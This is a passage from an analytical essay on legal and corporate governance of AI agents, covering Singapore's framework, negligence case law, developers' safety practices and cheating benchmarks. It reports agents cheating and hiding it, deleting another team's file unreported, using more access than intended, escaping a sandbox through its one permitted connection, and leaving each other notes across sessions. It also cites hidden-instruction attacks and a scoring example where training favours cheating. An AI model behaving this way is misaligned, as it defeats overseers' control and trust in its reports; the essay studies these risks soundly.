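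Companies may find some of the framework's ideas hard to avoid even without a new law. AsiaOne reports that Singapore's financial regulator is working with banks and AI companies on a system that would verify an agent's identity and authority before a transaction and keep a record for auditors. If banks refused payments from agents that failed this check, a company would need a verifiable identity for its agent to do business.

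### Voluntary standards as evidence in court

A voluntary standard can also gain legal force when a court decides what reasonable care required. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of knitting workers whose hearing had suffered from years of factory noise. A non-binding government code of 1972 had advised a limit of 90 decibels. Lower levels could still damage some people's hearing, but the court held that an ordinary employer could reasonably rely on the code until the late 1980s. A travel company that followed IMDA's framework could similarly argue that it had taken reasonable care.

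The protection has limits. English courts have held since *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968) that an employer who knows more than most about a danger may have to take more than the usual precautions. If the travel company's log showed a run of mistakes just after midnight, following general guidance would not excuse the company for ignoring them.

The fact that few other companies follow the framework would also be a weak excuse. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two American tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held these owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an inexpensive precaution.

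A claimant can also use the framework, mainly to prove that a danger was foreseeable and a precaution was practicable. IMDA's example of an erroneous action is an agent that makes appointments for the wrong date. Since January 2026, a company would have trouble arguing that the Lisbon mistake was unforeseeable.

An English court might give more weight to the allied agencies' guidance, because Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to write it. That could hurt the travel company, since a claimant would quote the advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks. The company could reply that the guidance is about cyber security and is presented as general material, not legal advice. In Singapore, the framework might help even the guesthouse owner. The courts there apply the same basic test for a duty of care to purely financial loss as to other harm, so she would have a better chance of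 bringing a claim than in England.

Much of IMDA's advice lists measures companies "should consider", so neither side in a legal dispute can easily rely on it. A company can say that it considered a measure and decided against it. The travel company's own policy is much easier to apply. If the log shows that the agent used a customer's last free change without her approval, the company broke its own rule. A court need not treat that as carelessness, because a company may set itself a higher standard than the law does, but the court would want an explanation. Some lawyers may therefore advise clients to keep their policies vague, which would make the policies less useful to the staff who have to follow them.

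Legislators can counter this by rewarding companies that adopt a definite standard. Under an Ohio law of 2018, a business that follows a recognised cyber security framework has a defence to certain claims after a data breach. Customers with enough bargaining power, such as a large employer that books its staff's travel through the company, could go further and write the approval rules into their contracts. They would then not have to prove that the company was careless if the agent broke those rules.

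## Companies' own rules for agents, and whether they keep them

AI developers were publishing rules for agents before most companies used agents. In December 2023 OpenAI released the white paper in which Shavit and colleagues proposed seven practices for keeping agents safe and accountable. The paper contains many of the guardrails that Singapore later recommended. Product documents, independent tests and the Hugging Face intrusion now make it possible to compare what developers wrote with what they did.

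### OpenAI's seven practices

Shavit and colleagues also divide responsibility among developer, deployer and user, but they define a deployer as anyone who builds or runs the product around the model, for example by writing its standing instructions and connecting it to tools. In the rebooking case, the software firm and the travel company would share that role. The paper leaves open how companies that share a role should split its duties, and that question is much of why the PocketOS deletion was hard to sort out.

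| Practice | What it involves | Known difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Checking suitability | The deployer or user tests the agent on each part of the task, then on the whole task in realistic conditions | Nobody can list every unusual situation in advance |
| Limits and approval | A person must approve some actions, and the agent cannot take others at all | People who approve many actions think less about each one |
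| Default behaviour | Without other instructions, the agent assumes that users want to keep their money, and chooses the least disruptive way to reach the goal | An agent that asks too many questions is tiresome and may pry |
| Legible reasoning | The user can read the agent's reasoning and a list of its actions | A model's written reasoning may not be what produced its decision |
| Automatic monitoring | A second AI system reviews what the agent thinks and does | It can double the running cost, so a rival that skips it can charge less |
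| Attributability | In high-stakes dealings, the agent carries an identifier that leads back to a person or company | Criminals will forge identifiers, and tracking threatens privacy |
| Interruptibility | The user can always stop the agent and any other agents it has started | Stopping halfway can leave a mess |

In addition to a stop button, the paper by Shavit and colleagues suggests that an agent prepare a fallback before it starts a task, in case someone interrupts it. In the paper's example, if someone stops an agent after it has invited two of the five people needed for a meeting, a script prepared in advance would tell those two that the meeting may not happen. A rebooking agent could similarly leave staff a list of the bookings it has changed and those it has not.

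The paper offered these practices as material for a future standard, not as commitments. It listed dozens of open questions and said the practices were not enough even for the AI systems of 2023. It also left out how to protect agents from being hijacked by attackers, and hijacking has since become one of the main dangers.

### From the paper to products

OpenAI built several of the practices into ChatGPT agent, which it launched in July 2025 to browse the web, run code and work in people's accounts. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), its safety document, describes two controls. OpenAI trained the model to ask for confirmation before actions that affect the outside world, such as buying something or sending an email. On sensitive sites, such as a bank's, a feature called Watch Mode paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the conversation.

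The model asked for confirmation only when it recognised that it should. In OpenAI's tests it did so 91% of the time, and 100% of the time for financial transactions. OpenAI thinks the 91% figure is too low because of flaws in the test. That is an impressive result for training, though a limit built into the payment system would be safer still.

The document is more useful to a deployer because it also reports where the model did worse than an earlier OpenAI agent. The model refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, in 89% of tests, compared with 98% for the earlier agent. When hidden instructions told it to fetch private data and leak it, the model resisted 67% of the time, compared with 75% for the earlier agent, though these tests left out the product's other defences, such as its automatic monitors. The model also passed all eight manual tests of whether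 it would share sensitive data by mistake, but eight tests prove little, because an agent that failed one time in five would still pass all of them about 17% of the time.

Anthropic and Google built similar controls into their web browser agents. Anthropic's Claude for Chrome asks the user before it buys or publishes anything. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that safeguards had cut the success rate of attacks using hidden instructions from 23.6% to 11.2%. In Google's design for its Chrome agent, published that December, a separate model checks each proposed action against the user's goal. This model receives only a description of the action, not the web page, to guard against hidden instructions hijacking it.

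The three developers also make rules for their customers. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment and credit without human review, and Google has a similar rule. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review output in high-risk areas, but since September 2025 this rule has applied only when the output goes to consumers. If the Rotterdam parcel company used an OpenAI or Google model to send 1,700 rejections that nobody had read, it would break its supplier's rules long before Article 26 of the AI Act applied to it. But the rejected applicants could not enforce those rules. The supplier could close the account if it noticed, but it would then lose a paying customer.

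### A danger OpenAI had already described

OpenAI's conduct before the Hugging Face intrusion looks worse in light of its own 2023 white paper. In it, Shavit and colleagues warned that existing sandboxes might not contain very capable agents, and asked how anyone could test a sandbox without risking a real escape. They recommended strong controls on an agent's network connections. They also asked how a monitor could catch an agent that stored information online to retrieve in a later session, which is close to what the agents did when they left each other notes in the package service.

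In July 2026 OpenAI ran agents with hacking skills under few safeguards and did not use the monitor it already had. This broke no promise, but OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that an escape was unforeseeable, because its own staff had written publicly about the risk two and a half years earlier.

A company can also keep a promise without being protected by it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets new laws on advanced AI, states that models run in sandboxes with restricted outgoing connections by default. The sandbox in July fitted that description, but the agents got out through its one permitted connection.

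### Microsoft's draft code for its models

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, a set of rules for the model itself that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that Microsoft's models would never resist correction or shutdown, would communicate in ways people can understand, and would treat any breach of the code as a failure. A model should therefore abandon a task rather than work around a rule. Under such a code, the agent at PocketOS should have reported its login problem and stopped.

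Whether a model learns this depends on how the developer scores it in training. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model can complete a task honestly 30% of the time, or can cheat and appear to succeed unless the grader catches it, which happens 60% of the time. If the developer gives one point for apparent success and none for either honest failure or detected cheating, an honest attempt earns 0.3 points on average and cheating earns 0.4, so training will favour cheating. If the developer also takes away a point for each detected breach, cheating earns an average of −0.2. A detected breach therefore has to score worse than an honest failure, especially on tasks that the model cannot complete honestly at all.

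Microsoft's code of conduct for AI models is still a draft, and the company had not used it in training when it was published. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, said the company would train its models on the code after six weeks of public comment. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the 37-page document is meant to guide development from 2027. Nobody yet knows whether it changes how a model behaves. Even if a model always accepts shutdown, the deployer still needs a way to shut it down and someone available to do so.

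Microsoft's rules for its own staff are more developed. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes an internal standard that now has separate chapters for developers' and deployers' duties. The company's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission, part of an international disclosure scheme, explains that staff must notify a central office of any use that could significantly affect someone's life opportunities, physical safety or human rights. Staff would have to report a hiring agent but probably not the rebooking agent, so this internal test has much the same gap as the EU's high-risk list.

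### How much companies disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are unusually open for their industry. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined the public documents of 30 prominent agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and gave the developers a chance to correct the entries. They found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four agents had their own system card, and all four came from those three companies.

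The 25 agents without published test results may still have been tested thoroughly. But a travel company that wants to buy one cannot tell from published information whether its developer was careful. The CMA expects a business to check that its supplier has taken appropriate steps, and for most agents on the market the business would have to ask for the evidence privately. A small business such as a florist probably wouldn't get an answer, though a large airline might.

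### Choosing a model by how often it cheats

Deployers now have some evidence that does not come from developers. On 1 December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It tests each model in 25 scenarios across 11 environments and repeats every variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

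Cheating rates differ greatly between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7, and reports that several models anyone can download also did badly. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0% of runs, so the developer's name is a poor guide, and a deployer needs the result for the exact version it will use.

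Suppose a company gives an agent 10,000 tasks a month, 100 of which give it a chance to cheat, and each act of cheating costs £50 to put right. A model that cheats on 1% of those 100 would cost the company £50 a month in repairs, and one that cheats on 60% would cost £3,000. The company should be willing to pay up to £2,950 a month more for the first model, even before counting harm to anyone else. By the Hand formula, it would be careless to choose the second to save £200 a month.

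Real savings are harder to calculate, because Gray Swan's percentages are averages over scenarios that may be nothing like the deployer's work. An agent that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, which would badly mislead a company whose tasks resembled that one scenario. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also stops buyers from checking how closely the items match their own tasks. A deployer can therefore use the tracker to draw up a shortlist, but should then test those models on its own tasks.

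Cheating may also be a sign of more serious misbehavior, as the title of Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) suggests. In support, InternetUA cites Anthropic research from August, in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously in other ways. However, the tracker measures only cheating, so a model with a perfect score could still make other mistakes, like the agent's misreading of "tomorrow".

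A deployer that has to use a model prone to cheating cannot rely on instructions alone to prevent it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave 22 models a set of security tasks, with and without instructions not to cheat. The strictest instructions cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, a worthwhile reduction for a few lines of text, but such instructions made four of the models cheat more often. The deployer also cannot rely on an agent to report its own cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on such tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. A reviewer should therefore check the result against the log instead of relying on the agent's account.

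### Inside companies that use many agents

Choosing a good model does little to help a company that has lost track of its agents. Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten AI governance practitioners and experts at large companies and surveyed 370 executives for *Agentic Explainability at Scale*. Some companies had given employees simple tools for building agents and ended up with thousands of agents, many unmonitored and without a clear owner. The interviewees said companies should first list their agents, because nobody can monitor or stop an agent they don't know exists.

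Another fear concerned inherited permissions, because an agent often runs with the access of the employee who created it. Suppose a ward manager who can read patients' records builds an agent to plan shifts, then shares it with a receptionist who isn't allowed to read them. If the receptionist asks the agent why a patient is on the ward, it may look up the answer. Singapore's rule that nobody should give an agent more access than they have themselves would not prevent this, because the manager did have that access. The agent should be able to use only what both the manager and the receptionist are allowed to see.

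Elsayed and Jones propose an "agent card" that would list each agent's owner, its connections, how independently it works, and evidence that it has only the access it needs. The card should draw its information automatically from the systems the agent uses, since an employee who builds an agent in an afternoon will not keep a form up to date. Some interviewees also wanted records of the agent's reasoning, which they found more useful than ordinary logs.

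In the survey, 80.2% of the executives rated automatic safeguards that block forbidden actions as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% said the same of audit trails. These figures show what executives say they want but not how many companies have it, and the interviews suggest that many do not. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, so they have an interest in finding a need for it. Other Credo AI experts also contributed to the study. The problems they describe are still believable, because the PocketOS agent also found and used more access than anyone had meant to give it.

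### What makes a promise binding

A company can usually drop an internal rule whenever it likes. Dropping a published rule is riskier, because the FTC can treat a false public claim as deceptive. But a claim has to be definite to be false, like "our agent always asks before it pays", which one log entry could disprove. A promise such as "we take safety seriously" commits a company to almost nothing. Cursor's "Destructive Guardrails" fell in between, since the phrase named a feature without specifying how often it worked. Companies therefore have a reason to publish vague promises or none, unless the law requires specifics.

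California now does this for the largest developers. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. OpenAI publishes its Frontier Governance Framework under that law, and the document also summarises how the company follows the EU's code of practice for advanced models. A promise in the framework is therefore more binding than a practice in the 2023 white paper. But the framework is about catastrophes, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. The Lisbon booking and the PocketOS deletion were far less serious.

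Directors can make it harder for managers to abandon a rule quietly. OpenAI's framework requires staff to present important changes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish company, and to publish the changes with reasons within 30 days. Directors who ignore a central risk may also face a lawsuit. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a claim against the directors of an ice cream maker that had no board-level system for monitoring food safety, after contaminated ice cream killed three people. But the claim belonged to the company and its shareholders, so the same duty would not help a person harmed by an agent. A committee that reviews policy changes also cannot tell whether staff are following the policy if it never sees alerts like the one of 27 June.

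An outside auditor can check whether a company keeps its own rules. OpenAI already has independent audits of its information security. For the dangers of the models themselves, its framework says only that the company "may" seek the views of outside experts. The kind of audit also matters. In July 2026, OpenAI would have passed an audit that checked only whether it had a monitoring procedure. An auditor who asked for the monitor's output from twenty randomly chosen test runs might have found that nobody had switched it on.

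The most direct way for a deployer to hold a supplier to a promise is to put it in their contract. Microsoft (2023) voluntarily committed to follow the AI risk framework of NIST, the American standards agency, and to attest to its customers that it does. A customer who signed a contract because of a false attestation might have a claim for misrepresentation, but a general framework leaves so much to the company's judgement that an attestation would seldom be plainly false. The travel company would do better to have its supplier promise that the agent cannot exchange a ticket without the customer's code and that the supplier will give two weeks' notice of any new model. The contract should also say that the usual cap on damages will not apply if the supplier breaks either promise.

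Under English law, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets the parties to such a contract give an outsider the right to enforce a term, and they can identify the outsider by description instead of by name. The travel company and its supplier could promise compensation to "any hotel whose booking the agent cancels by mistake", and the guesthouse owner could sue under a contract she had never seen. Commercial contracts usually exclude the Act, and few companies would offer this protection unless a large customer or a regulator pressed them.

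### Reputation management, or a first draft of the law?

Critics regard companies' own rules as a way to look responsible and keep regulators away. Some historical evidence supports this view. After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, the American chemical industry adopted a voluntary safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in a 2000 study that its members were reducing their pollution more slowly than comparable companies outside it. The programme had no effective penalties at the time, so a company could join to improve its reputation and change very little.

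AI companies face similar temptations. Shavit and colleagues predicted "adoption races", in which a company deploys an unreliable agent because it thinks a rival has already done so. Such a company can publish excellent principles and still cut back on monitoring, because customers see the price and features but not the monitoring. Companies in the AI Agent Index disclose little, as one would expect if most of them saw little to gain from being checked.

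Lawmakers have often taken their rules from companies. In 2023, METR proposed that developers commit in advance to stronger safeguards as their models became more dangerous. Anthropic adopted such a policy that year, and OpenAI acknowledges that its approach draws on the proposal. In 2025, California required large developers to publish and follow such a framework. Because companies were already using these frameworks, legislators could see that the idea was workable, and the companies could hardly call it impossible.

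This reply supports voluntary rules as a first step but does not show that they are enough without a law. Legislators who copy companies' rules may also copy their priorities. The companies' frameworks concentrated on catastrophes, and so does California's law, which leaves ordinary losses to existing rules. A better practice to copy next is having agents ask before they spend a user's money. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all built agents that do this, though no law specifically required it. If legislators made it compulsory and required the payment system to enforce it, other companies would have to do little that the leading ones have not already shown to be practical.
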